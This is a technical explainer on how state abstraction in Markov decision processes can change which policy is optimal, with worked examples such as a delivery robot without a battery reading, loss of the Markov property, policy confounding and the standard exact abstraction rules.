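# How state abstraction changes which policy counts as optimal

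## States, policies and what it means to merge states

State abstraction means treating different situations as the same when deciding what to do. A route planner does this when it ignores the weather, and so does a neural network that turns a camera image into a short list of numbers. The simplified problem is easier to solve, but its best course of action may be a poor one in the original problem, and solving the simplified problem does not reveal this.

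State abstraction is studied in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act from reward, and in planning, where the agent has a full model of its world from the start. Merging states to shrink a decision problem goes back to work by Fox and Whitt in the 1970s.

### The original problem

Both fields usually describe a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) also includes the probability of starting in each state, which matters once states merge.

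Suppose a delivery robot works from a depot. Its battery is either full or low, and at each step it can deliver or charge. Delivering on a full battery earns a reward of 10 and leaves the battery low. Delivering on a low battery strands the robot and earns a reward of −20 for the tow, after which staff return it to the depot with a full battery. Charging earns nothing and leaves the battery full. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9.

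A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by γ once for every step of delay, so that a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and V\*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s. Q\*(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The two optimal quantities define each other:

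Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s,a) V\*(s′), with V\*(s) = max over a of Q\*(s,a).

The robot's best policy is to deliver when its battery is full and charge when it is low. That gives V\*(full) = 10 + 0.9 V\*(low) and V\*(low) = 0.9 V\*(full), so V\*(full) = 52.6 and V\*(low) = 47.4. Delivering on a low battery would be worth −20 + 0.9 × 52.6 = 27.4, well below the 47.4 from charging.

An agent that does not know T and R can learn Q\* from experience. The standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the pair just tried part of the way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate at the next state. If the agent keeps trying every pair and the fraction moved shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to Q\*.

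All of this assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not help predict the next state and reward. The robot's problem has this property because the battery level and the chosen action determine what happens next. Without the battery reading, the property fails because the result of the next delivery then depends on what the robot did before.

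### Merging states

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps each state of the original problem, called a ground state, to an abstract state. Ground states that map to the same abstract state form a block. Many common data preparation steps fit this definition, though the people who take them may not think of them as decisions about states.

The simplest way to merge states is to drop a variable. In Abel's example, an agent walks down a wide hallway towards an exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect the best move, so φ can keep only the distance along the hall, which reduces a grid of N × M cells to M abstract states. φ can also merge states by binning a continuous measurement. For example, rounding every real number up to the next integer puts everything above 3 and up to 4 in one block. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed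 systems* (2026) describes this kind of aggregation as the typical way to get an approximate solution when the state space is large or continuous.

Clustering handles many measurements at once. The k-means algorithm places k centres among the data points and assigns each point to its nearest centre, so the blocks are the k regions around the centres. However, states with similar measurements are not necessarily alike for control. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, use a five-cell grid that bends round a wall. The two ends of the path are two cells apart in a straight line but four moves apart along the path, and a clustering method based on straight-line distance would treat them as neighbours.

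An encoder is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps observations to a representation. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a map from a sequence of observations to a vector, and defines the policy on those vectors. Two camera images seldom get exactly the same vector, but the layers that take the vectors as input tend to treat close ones almost alike, so an encoder's blocks have no sharp boundaries. The training objective determines what the encoder discards, so the designer controls this only indirectly.

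A summary of history is also an abstraction, but it merges whole histories instead of ground states. Congeduti and Oliehoek note in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes* that the distinction between merging histories and merging states is slight, since a history can itself serve as a state. A good summary can be very short. Suppose the delivery robot has no battery sensor but starts with a full battery and remembers whether its last step earned 10. The battery is low if that step earned 10 and full otherwise, so the robot needs only this one bit of its history.

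For two abstractions of the same problem, φ₁ is finer than φ₂, and φ₂ is coarser than φ₁, if φ₂ merges every pair of states that φ₁ merges. The finest abstraction keeps every state separate, and the coarsest puts all states into one block. Many pairs of abstractions can't be ordered this way. For example, an abstraction that keeps only the robot's battery level is neither finer nor coarser than one that keeps only its position.

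### Why anyone does it

States are usually merged because there are too many of them. The time needed to solve an MDP grows with the number of states, and each added variable multiplies that number. Six sensors with ten levels each give a million combinations. Lack of data becomes a problem even sooner. With 100 states and four actions there are 400 state-action pairs, and observing each one fifty times would take 20,000 steps of experience even if the steps were spread perfectly evenly. Merging the states into ten blocks would reduce this to 2,000. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of φ as a trade-off between approximating the original problem well, which favors a finer abstraction, and estimating accurately from the available data, which favors a coarser one. With little data, a crude φ can therefore produce a better policy than a faithful one.

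People also abstract states so that they can read the resulting policy. An expert can review a policy with twelve rows and object to a specific one, but no one can do this with a million rows.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, tested compressed versions of several small benchmark tasks and found that performance stayed near-optimal after a substantial part of the information about states and actions was discarded. But Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020), in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, note that a φ that maps everything to a single state trivially loses the good policies. The delivery robot example quantifies this loss.

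### Three policies with a claim to be optimal

Suppose an engineer drops the battery level from the robot's state and adds no memory to replace it. The full and low states then form one block. A policy that depends only on the abstract state must behave identically in both, delivering with some fixed probability p and charging otherwise. "Optimal" could now refer to any of three policies.

The ground-optimal policy is the best in the original problem: deliver when full, charge when low. From a full battery its return is 52.6.

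The best expressible policy is the best, still judged in the original problem, among those that act alike throughout each block. For a given p, the values satisfy V(low) = −20p + 0.9 V(full) and V(full) = p(10 + 0.9 V(low)) + (1 − p) × 0.9 V(full). Solving them gives

V(full) = (10p − 18p²) / (0.1 + 0.09p).

Always charging (p = 0) yields a return of 0, and always delivering (p = 1) yields −42.1. The return peaks at 11.2 very close to p = 1/4, so choosing at random with this probability beats both fixed choices. In an ordinary finite MDP, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Here, merging the states has hidden a fact that the robot needs, and randomising is a way to hedge.

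The best expressible policy can also depend on where the robot starts. From a low battery, the best p is about 0.18, which yields 5.8, compared with 5.1 for p = 1/4. From a full battery, p = 0.18 yields only 10.5, less than p = 1/4 does, so neither policy is better in both states. Vereecken and colleagues note that in an original MDP one policy attains the best value in every state, but merging states may leave several candidate policies that a state-by-state comparison cannot rank. Abel chooses between them by averaging their values over the starting states. In this example, the robot starts with a full battery.

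The abstract-optimal policy is the best policy in the abstract MDP, the smaller problem whose rewards and transitions are averages over each block. These averages are weighted, with a share for each ground state. Suppose the engineer takes the shares from old logs, where the battery is full in 90 per cent of the records because staff kept topping it up by hand. Delivering then earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average, and charging earns 0. Every action leads back to the one abstract state, so the abstract-optimal policy is to deliver every time.

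| Policy | Judged in | What the robot does | True return from full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-optimal | Original problem, all policies | Delivers when full, charges when low | 52.6 |
| Best expressible | Original problem, policies that act alike in each block | Delivers one time in four, at random | 11.2 |
| Abstract-optimal | Abstract MDP | Always delivers | −42.1 |

### Two ways to lose

Value loss is how much lower a policy's return is than the ground-optimal policy's return in the original problem. The robot that always delivers has a value loss of 94.7, which comes from two sources.

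Of that total, 41.4 is the gap between the ground-optimal policy and the best expressible one. The ground-optimal policy treats full and low differently, which no policy can do after the merger. Better algorithms and more data do not reduce this gap; the robot needs a finer φ or some memory. Vereecken and colleagues prove in general that the finer of two abstractions can express every policy the coarser one can, so merging further never makes a new policy expressible.

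The remaining 53.3 is the gap between the best expressible policy, delivering one time in four, and always delivering, which the abstract MDP ranks first because of the averages it uses. Congeduti and Oliehoek explain that such averages use a fixed weighting for an uncertainty that depends on history, and warn that the resulting policy may be "completely ineffective". Here, the battery is certainly low straight after a successful delivery, yet the abstract MDP still gives it a 90 per cent chance of being full.

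Merging states can make a worse policy optimal in the abstract MDP even when the ground-optimal policy can still be expressed there. Suppose the robot chooses between two corridors. The left one gives a reward of −1 and leads to door A, where dropping the parcel earns 10. The right one gives no reward and leads to door B, where dropping it earns 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and going right is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Dropping the parcel is optimal at both doors, so the policy "go left, then drop" can still be expressed after the doors are merged into one state. But both corridors now lead to that same state, and going left still has a reward of −1. The abstract-optimal policy therefore goes right, however the two doors are weighted, and loses 6.2 in the ground MDP.

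For this reason, Abel says that preserving a good policy is necessary but not sufficient for learning good behaviour. Checking only whether merged states have the same best action will miss the case of the two doors.

### What "silently" means

In both examples, the abstract MDP is a valid decision problem, and the solver converges to a policy that is optimal for it. For the robot without a battery reading, the solver would also return an expected value of 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70. The policy's true value in the original problem is −42.1, and the most any policy can achieve there is 52.6. A few days of operation would reveal the tows, but an engineer working only from logs would see a converged solution with a high value.

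Rosas shows that the error in the values computed through an abstraction is at most the sum of two terms, divided by 1 − γ. The first is a learning error, which measures how far the solver is from a consistent solution to the abstract problem. The second bounds the error due to the abstraction itself, and depends on how differently the merged states behave. More training shrinks the learning error towards zero but does not change the abstraction term. At γ = 0.9, the division multiplies the remaining sum by ten. Because the result is an upper limit, a large abstraction term does not prove that the policy is bad, but it does mean that convergence alone cannot guarantee the policy is good.

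The same holds for an agent that learns as it goes. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) takes an optimistic learner, which explores by assuming the best about whatever it has not yet tried, and runs it unchanged on merged states. The abstraction error adds to the agent's loss, and the agent does not know how large the error is.

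## How merged states become a new decision problem, and when it stops being Markov

Two formulas turn an abstraction φ and a weighting w into an abstract MDP. For a block z and an action a, the abstract reward is

R_φ(z,a) = Σ w(s) R(s,a), summed over the ground states s in z.

The abstract probability of moving from z to a block z′ is

T_φ(z′ | z,a) = Σ w(s) T(z′ | s,a), again summed over s in z,

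where T(z′ | s,a) is the chance of landing anywhere in z′ after taking a in s. The weights w(s) lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 within each block. Any weights of this kind give a valid MDP, so, as Vereecken and colleagues point out, the same ground MDP and the same φ allow many different abstract MDPs. Their optimal policies can differ too.

Suppose φ merges two states, s and t. Action a gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in s and 0.1 in t, while action b always gives 0.6 in both states. Suppose also that the chosen action does not affect which state comes next, so only the immediate reward matters. The ground-optimal policy then takes a in s and b in t.

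In the merged state, b has value 0.6 whatever the weights are, but the value of a depends on them. With w(s) = 0.8, a has value 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so a is optimal. With w(s) = 0.2, a has value 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so b is optimal. Only the weights differ between the two cases, and the optimal action changes at w(s) = 0.625.

If the agent spends 80 per cent of its time in s, always taking a is the best expressible policy. It earns 0.74 per step, against 0.84 for the ground-optimal policy. The loss is larger when the weights come from one setting and the agent works in another. For example, an agent that learned to take a from data with w(s) = 0.8, but then spends only 20 per cent of its time in s, earns 0.26 per step, whereas taking b would earn 0.6.

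### Where the weights come from

The formulas make w look like something the designer picks, but this seldom happens. Most people estimate an abstract model by counting: they collect every record in which the agent took action a somewhere in the block, then average the rewards and tally the next abstract states. Each ground state then gets a weight equal to its share of those records. Starre, Loog and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations*, write this weight as

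w(s,a) = (times the agent took a in s) / (times the agent took a anywhere in the block).

They stress that these weights are not fixed in advance. The weights change with every step of experience and depend on both the policy and chance.

Learning without a model has the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan studied Q-learning on a fixed set of clusters, with data from a fixed behaviour policy that keeps trying every action in every state. They proved that the estimates converge to the solution of an MDP over the clusters, in which each ground state is weighted by its long-run frequency under that policy. The learned Q-values therefore depend on the behaviour policy. If every ground state has its own table entry, the estimates converge to Q\* under any such policy.

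The weight in the counting formula depends on the action as well as the state, which matters when whoever gathered the data could see what φ drops. Suppose s and t are equally common, and a human operator who can tell them apart takes a 90 per cent of the time in s and 10 per cent of the time in t. Of the records with action a, 90 per cent then come from s, so the estimated reward of a is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The abstract-optimal policy therefore takes a every time and earns 0.5 per step, less than the 0.6 from b. The operator did average 0.82 when taking a, but no policy on the merged state can reproduce that. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, make the general point that weights built from the true sampling distribution depend on the action. They criticise earlier theory for using a w(s) that ignores the action,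 since an agent can't learn such a weighting from its data.

### Losing the Markov property in five states

Even with sensible weights, an average can hide the order of events. Vereecken and colleagues illustrate this with five states: 1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 4. From state 1, action a leads to 2a and action b leads to 2b. Taking a in 2a leads to state 3 and gives a reward of 0, while taking a in 2b leads to state 4 and gives a reward of 1. The current state and action fully determine the next step.

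Now let φ merge 2a and 2b into state 2. An observer who sees only abstract states watches the agent go from 1 to 2 and wants to predict the effect of taking action a next.

- If the agent took a in state 1, it is really in 2a. The probability of reaching state 3 is 1, and the reward is 0.
- If the agent took b in state 1, it is really in 2b. The probability of reaching state 3 is 0, and the reward is 1.

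The current abstract state and action are the same in both cases, but the prediction depends on the previous action, which violates the Markov property.

Solving the abstract MDP still requires a single probability of moving from 2 to 3. If the behaviour policy took each action half the time in state 1, both weights are 0.5, so the abstract MDP has a transition probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0.5. No actual visit gives that reward. Worse, as with the two delivery doors, b has no advantage in state 1 of the abstract MDP unless the first step's reward depends on the action, even though b is the only route to the later reward.

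Remembering one action would repair this example, but sometimes no fixed length of memory is enough. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with two end states, each next to its own middle state, and an abstraction that merges the two middle states. One action takes the agent from an end into the middle and, if repeated, keeps it there. The other action takes it back out. An agent that enters from the left end and leaves at once is certain to return to the left end, but an abstract model that weights the two merged states equally gives this outcome a probability of 0.5. If the agent repeats the first action N times in the middle before leaving, predicting where it will go requires knowing where it was N + 1 steps earlier, and N has no upper limit.

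### What the failure breaks

Once the merged states stop being Markov, their transition probabilities are no longer fixed. To predict correctly, the agent would have to replace w with a belief, which gives a probability for each ground state in the block based on everything that has happened so far. The problem is then a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only a signal that depends on the state. Allen and colleagues add that the difficulty gets worse when the policy changes, as it does throughout learning. An algorithm with a guaranteed limit on its mistakes in the ground MDP can make arbitrarily many in the abstract one.

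The guarantees themselves also lose their footing. A model-based learner estimates T(s′ | s,a) by counting where it went after taking a in s. If the N samples are independent and come from the same distribution, a standard result limits the chance of a bad estimate. Measure the error by adding up the absolute errors over all next states. The probability that this total reaches ε is then at most

(2^|S| − 2) e^(−Nε²/2),

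where |S| is the number of states. Samples from an ordinary MDP are not quite independent, because the agent's later visits depend on where it went earlier. Starre and colleagues explain that the limit holds anyway, since every sample for a given state and action comes from the same distribution and the Markov property takes care of the rest. After merging, neither of these is assured.

Their counterexample has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 form block A, state 3 is block B and state 4 is block C. From state 1 the agent goes to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4. From state 2 the probabilities are reversed. B always leads to state 1, and C always leads to state 2. The agent starts in state 1.

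The first exit from A goes to B with probability 0.6. The second exit goes to B with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, since the agent may be in either state by then. If the two exits were independent, both would go to B with probability 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The true probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a first exit to B puts the agent back in state 1, where B is again the more likely exit. Starre and colleagues note that earlier work on learning from abstract states regularly assumed independent samples, sometimes without saying so.

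They also offer a repair that compares the learned model with the abstract MDP whose weights match how often the agent visited each ground state. Given the past, each sample's deviation from its expected value then averages zero, so a weaker result for such sequences, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, applies. The total error stays within ε with probability at least 1 − 2^|S̄| e^(−Nε²/8), where |S̄| is the number of abstract states.

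The repaired formula divides by 8 in the exponent where the standard one divides by 2, so it requires roughly four times as much data. With three abstract states, an error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the standard formula requires about 960 samples of each state-action pair and the repaired one about 4,060. An engineer with a simulator can avoid collecting the extra data by drawing independent samples directly.

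The repaired guarantee ensures only that the learned model is close to some abstract MDP. The weights that define this MDP can be known only in hindsight, and they keep changing as the agent learns. The guarantee does not ensure that the MDP's optimal policy performs well in the original problem. Starre and colleagues guarantee the policy's performance only by also assuming that merged states have similar rewards and similar transitions between blocks.

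### Markov, and still a worse optimum

The Markov property doesn't settle that separate matter. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin at each step to set a context, red or blue. The agent has two actions, one for each colour. The matching action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. An agent that sees the context can get a reward of 1 at every step.

If φ drops the context, only one abstract state remains. Either action then gives an average reward of 0.5 and leads back to the same state. History does not help, because each toss is independent of earlier ones. The abstract problem is Markov, but the best average reward falls from 1 to 0.5 per step, which lowers the total discounted return from 10 to 5 at a discount factor of 0.9.

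The abstract model in this example is also accurate. It predicts 0.5 per step, and the agent gets 0.5, whereas the delivery robot without a battery reading did far worse than its model predicted. More data, better weights and longer memory would all leave the return at 0.5. The abstraction would pass statistical tests for Markov violations because it has none.

Allen and colleagues, who train encoders to keep the Markov property, published a similar example. They alter their four-state problem so that the entering action leads to either middle state with equal probability, wherever the agent was before. Every history that ends in the merged state then gives the same 50–50 belief about which middle state the agent is in, so the abstraction is Markov. The exit action still leads to a different end from each middle state, but their definition ignores this difference because a policy on the merged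 state has to act the same way in both. The definition therefore assumes the restriction on policies and doesn't account for the reward lost because of it.

### Not Markov, and still optimal

The reverse also happens. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, starts from the most general case, in which every history counts as a ground state of its own and nothing guarantees that the merged process is Markov. The condition he needs concerns Q\*. For each action, Q\* may differ by at most ε between any two histories in the same block. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the abstract-optimal policy then has a value loss of at most

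2ε / (1 − γ)².

If ε is zero, the abstract-optimal policy is also ground-optimal. The result holds for every weighting, including weightings that depend on the action.

The proof shows why the weights don't matter. Let δ be the largest gap between an action's optimal value in the abstract MDP and its Q\* in any member of the block. An abstract value is computed by looking one step ahead and then using abstract values that are off by at most δ, so after discounting it lies within γδ of the weighted average of Q\* over the block. Q\* varies by at most ε within the block, so that average lies within ε of each member's Q\* under any weights. Therefore δ ≤ γδ + ε, which gives δ ≤ ε / (1 − γ). Choosing an action using these values loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ) in a single decision, and doing so at every step loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in total.

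One of Hutter's examples has four ground states named 00, 01, 10 and 11, and φ keeps only the last digit. The merged state 0 is not Markov, because the next state always ends in 1 from 10 but only half the time from 00. States 00 and 10 still have the same value, because the difference in their rewards exactly offsets the difference in their transitions. At a discount factor of 0.9, states ending in 1 have a value of 5.26 and states ending in 0 have a value of 4.74. State 10 gives no reward, so its value is 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74. State 00 gives a reward of 0.24 and then moves to either kind of state with equal chance, so its value is 0.24 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.74.

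Actions have no effect in that example, so the agent cannot choose wrongly. Majeed and Hutter give an example where actions matter, in which an agent walks across a grid to a target. The grid is nearly symmetrical about a diagonal, so an abstraction can merge each cell with its mirror image. In one cell, going up leads to a neighbour with value 3.74 and going down leads to one with value 3.01. They reverse the two moves in that cell alone, then add 0.73γ to the reward for up and subtract 0.73γ from the reward for down. The cell now behaves quite differently from its mirror image, but its Q\* values have not changed, and the merger remains safe. Their theorem also covers abstractions that merge actions along with states, with a bound of 4ε / (1 − γ)².

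These bounds are loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With ε = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, Hutter's bound allows a loss of 2 out of a highest possible return of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of 200 when no return can exceed 100, so it guarantees nothing. The exact version avoids this problem, but few real mergers satisfy it. The merged states s and t are far from satisfying it, since the value of action a differs between them by 0.8.

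Hutter also proves a result with a different condition. If all members of a block have the same V\* and share an optimal action, the abstract-optimal policy is again ground-optimal. Sharing an optimal action is not enough by itself, as he shows with two states, 0 and 1, and a discount factor of zero, so that only the next reward counts:

| Action | Reward in state 0 | Reward in state 1 | Leads to |
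|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1/6 | 1 | State 0 |
| β | 0 | 1/2 | Either state, with equal chance |

Action α gives a higher reward than β in both states. Suppose we merge the states and weight each action's rewards by how often the agent is in each state in the long run if it always takes that action. Under α the agent is always in state 0, so α is worth 1/6. Under β it spends half its time in each state, so β is worth 1/4 and becomes the abstract-optimal action. These averages correctly measure long-run reward per step, which is higher under β, but in the original problem only the next reward counts. Hutter finds the same reversal in this example for every discount factor below 2/5, and other examples produce it at any discount factor.

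The guarantee weakens when V\* is only nearly equal across a block. Even when the states in a block share an optimal action, Hutter left open whether the value loss stays bounded. Majeed and Hutter report that, without a shared optimal action, a deterministic abstract policy can be arbitrarily worse than the ground-optimal one.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the exact result to Q-learning, in which the agent learns as it acts. The estimates converge even though the dynamics depend on the whole history, provided that Q\* depends only on the abstract state. The proof does not cover cases where Q\* is only nearly the same within a block, and Q-learning with approximate values is known to diverge in some problems.

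All of these conditions refer to Q\* or V\*, which nobody has before solving the original problem. They explain why a non-Markov abstraction may work well, but an engineer can't check them directly from the data.

### Markov only along the usual path

If the agent in the five-state problem has learned to take b in state 1 every time, state 2a no longer occurs. In the agent's experience, taking a in the merged state 2 then always leads to state 4 and pays 1, so the abstraction looks Markov until something pushes the agent into 2a.

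Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, named this effect policy confounding. They call a representation π-Markov if it predicts rewards and its own next value correctly in every state that policy π visits, for every action that π takes there. Such a representation can need fewer variables than one that is Markov everywhere, and it needs none if π never moves. To test for confounding, they fix a value of the representation and compare the reward the agent expects while following π with the reward it would expect if placed directly in any ground state of the block, including those π never visits. If the two differ, or if the predicted next states differ, the policy has confounded the representation. They prove that this always happens when a π-Markov representation uses fewer variables than a minimal Markov one.

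Their main experiment uses a maze in which the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong goal and −0.1 for every step. The agent can remember what it has seen, and at first it needs to remember the signal throughout the maze. But once it always takes the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location indicates the colour, so it can forget the signal without losing any reward.

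Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and periodically evaluated them in a copy with ice in the middle that makes the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. Both mazes have the same goals and signal, and the detours the ice causes are also possible in the original. They compared two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, averaging over ten runs. PPO learns only from data gathered under its current policy, while DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, learns from a buffer of past experience.

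With PPO, the return in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once the agent had settled on its two paths. Inspecting the learned representations confirmed that the policy did not use variables it needed. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 steps stayed optimal in both mazes long after it had converged. With a buffer of 10,000 steps, its return in the icy maze also fell, because recent, nearly identical trajectories had replaced the varied early ones.

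In the averaging formulas, each cell on the upper path is a block with two members: the agent is there after a green signal, or it is there after a purple one. Early in training, both members have some weight. The converged policy gives green all the weight, so its logs don't show the problem. The ice changes the weights again without changing anything the agent can see from its location.

Adding randomness helped in this maze. DQN with the small buffer did well on ice when it kept taking a random action 10 per cent of the time, and PPO did not deteriorate when random actions replaced 20 per cent of its own. Random noise was not enough in another task, where an agent had to collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, probably because random steps seldom bring an agent to the door without the key. The effect does not depend on memory either. In a third task, the agent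 could see its full position but still learned to ignore its row, since its preferred route never left the top row.

All three tasks are small grids designed to show the effect, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common it is in realistic settings. They do cite earlier studies in which agents used timers, their own posture or their previous actions to track their progress through a task. A follow-up paper, *Breaking Habits* (2025), lists further reports and distinguishes policy confounding from the false correlations found in imitation learning, where an agent copies recorded behaviour and does not help create the correlations it learns.

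## Which exact merging rules keep the optimal policy

The safe mergers described so far all depend on some equality between the merged states, such as equal Q\* values. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted such conditions into five rules. Each rule lets φ put two ground states, s and t, in the same block only if they agree in a particular respect. From finest to coarsest, the rules are:

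1. The model rule: for every action, s and t give the same reward and the same probability of landing in each block. This condition is also known as bisimulation.
2. The all-policies rule: for every action a and every policy π, Q^π(s,a) = Q^π(t,a). Here Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking a in s and following π afterwards.
3. The Q\* rule: for every action a, Q\*(s,a) = Q\*(t,a).
4. The action-and-value rule: s and t share a best action, and V\*(s) = V\*(t).
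5. The action rule: s and t share a best action.

Two states, s and t, show how the rules differ when the discount factor is 0.9. In s, every action gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the task. In t, every action gives no reward and leads to a third state, u, where every action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The model rule keeps s and t separate because their rewards differ, but the all-policies rule merges them because both have a value of 0.9 under every policy.

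Now suppose that only one action in u pays 1 and the others pay nothing. If a policy picks an action in u that pays nothing, t is worth 0, so the all-policies rule separates s from t. The Q\* rule still merges them because an optimal policy picks the action that pays. Next, suppose one action in s pays only 0.5. That action's Q\* is now 0.5 in s and 0.9 in t, so the Q\* rule separates the states. The action-and-value rule still merges them because they share a best action and a value of 0.9. Finally, suppose the other actions in s pay 9. The states' values now differ by a factor of ten, and only the action rule still merges them.

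Abel repeats the usual statement that every merger allowed by one rule is also allowed by all the coarser ones, in any MDP. For the all-policies rule, this is true only if "every policy" means every policy that acts the same way in all the states of a block. Suppose that in both s and t working gives a reward of 1, resting gives 0, and the agent stays where it is either way. The model rule merges the two states. But consider a policy that works in s and rests in t. With a discount factor of 0.9, resting once in s and then following this policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while doing the same in t is worth 0. The all-policies rule would therefore forbid the merger if it counted this policy.

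With that reading, the all-policies rule still keeps an optimal policy. If a policy takes the same action throughout each block, the states in a block have the same action values under that policy. They can therefore all switch to the same highest-valued action. Repeating this step is policy iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, and it ends at a ground-optimal policy that still takes the same action throughout each block.

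*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists what each rule guarantees for planning and for Q-learning on the merged states. The greedy policy in the last column takes the action with the highest learned value in each block.

| Rule | Is the abstract-optimal policy ground-optimal? | Does Q-learning converge? | Is the learned greedy policy ground-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
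| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All-policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Q\* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action-and-value | Yes | Guaranteed only with a fixed behaviour policy | Yes |
| Action | Not always | Guaranteed only with a fixed behaviour policy | Not always |

### Why equal Q\* values are enough

The Q\* rule is the ε = 0 case of Hutter's result. Looking one step ahead then gives the same Q\*(s,a) for every state in a block, so averaging over the block leaves that value unchanged, whatever the weights. The abstract-optimal policy therefore picks an action that is optimal in every state in the block.

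With a small extension, the argument also covers the action-and-value rule. It is unchanged for the shared best action. Another action, b, may have different Q\* values in different members, but none of them exceeds V\*, so their weighted average does not either. Action b can tie with the best action only if it is also optimal in every member with nonzero weight, so choosing b after a tie can be suboptimal only in members with zero weight.

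The same reasoning explains why Q-learning may not settle under the action-and-value rule. Suppose the best action is worth 5 in both s and t, while another action, b, is worth 4 in s and 0 in t. The estimate for b moves towards 4 when the agent spends more time in s and towards 0 when it spends more time in t, so it can drift indefinitely if the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The greedy policy is still right, because the estimate never settles above 5.

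The model rule gives a stronger guarantee than the Q\* rule. Congeduti and Oliehoek show that every weighting produces the same abstract MDP under the model rule. Under the Q\* rule, different weightings can produce abstract MDPs with different rewards and transitions but the same optimal values.

*Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) gives a short proof for the model rule in tasks that last a fixed number of steps. The agent minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. Merged states are assumed to have the same final cost. One step earlier, each action costs the same in every member of a block and leads to each block with the same probability, so its total expected cost is also the same. Repeating this argument back to the start shows that the best abstract policy is also best in the original problem. The proof needs these equalities for every action, including those the current policy never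 takes.

Some problems satisfy the model rule by design. In *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) study tasks whose state combines a part that matters with noise, such as a video playing in the background of a camera image. The noise changes on its own, whatever the agent does, and doesn't affect rewards or the part that matters. Dropping the noise satisfies the model rule exactly, even though the number of possible images is enormous.

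A proof can also establish the Q\* rule without anyone computing Q\*. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) gives such a proof for an agent that handles pegs and disks and focuses on one part of the scene at a time. The proof suggests that the agent must be able to see pegs, disks, pegs already placed, and empty space to learn the optimal policy.

### A policy that can be written down but not learned

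The action rule fails because a representation that can express the optimal policy may still be too coarse for learning it. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) credit this observation to McCallum (1995) and illustrate it with a four-state task.

Two variables, X and Y, each equal to 0 or 1, describe the states. The agent has two actions, which Jong and Stone draw as solid and dashed arrows. It starts with X = 0 and makes two choices, with no discounting.

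- From either state with X = 0, solid pays 0 and leads to a state with X = 1 where both actions pay 3 and end the task.
- From either state with X = 0, dashed pays 1 and leads to the other state with X = 1. There, solid pays 0 and dashed pays 1, and both end the task.

The two states with X = 1 are therefore worth 3 and 1. When X = 0, solid is worth 0 + 3 = 3 and dashed is worth 1 + 1 = 2. Taking solid when X = 0 and dashed when X = 1 is optimal, and this policy does not depend on Y. Jong and Stone ran ordinary Q-learning once on all four states. After 50 episodes, the values in the two states with X = 0 were 2.81 and 2.93 for solid and 1.92 and 1.48 for dashed, so the agent ranked the actions correctly in both.

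Now drop Y. Let w be the weight of the state worth 3 within the block X = 1. In that block, solid is worth 3w and dashed is worth 3w + (1 − w) = 1 + 2w, so dashed is at least as good and the block's value is 1 + 2w. From X = 0, both actions lead to this block:

- solid is worth 0 + (1 + 2w) = 1 + 2w
- dashed is worth 1 + (1 + 2w) = 2 + 2w

The dashed action is ahead by exactly 1 for every w, so the abstract-optimal policy takes it both times and earns 2 instead of 3. As with the two delivery doors, the better action is better only because of where it leads, and the merger removes that difference.

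Abel lists the action rule with a value loss of zero. This is correct because Abel measures the loss of the best policy that can be expressed after the merger, and "solid, then dashed" is still available. The zero loss does not describe the policy that a planner or a Q-learner will find.

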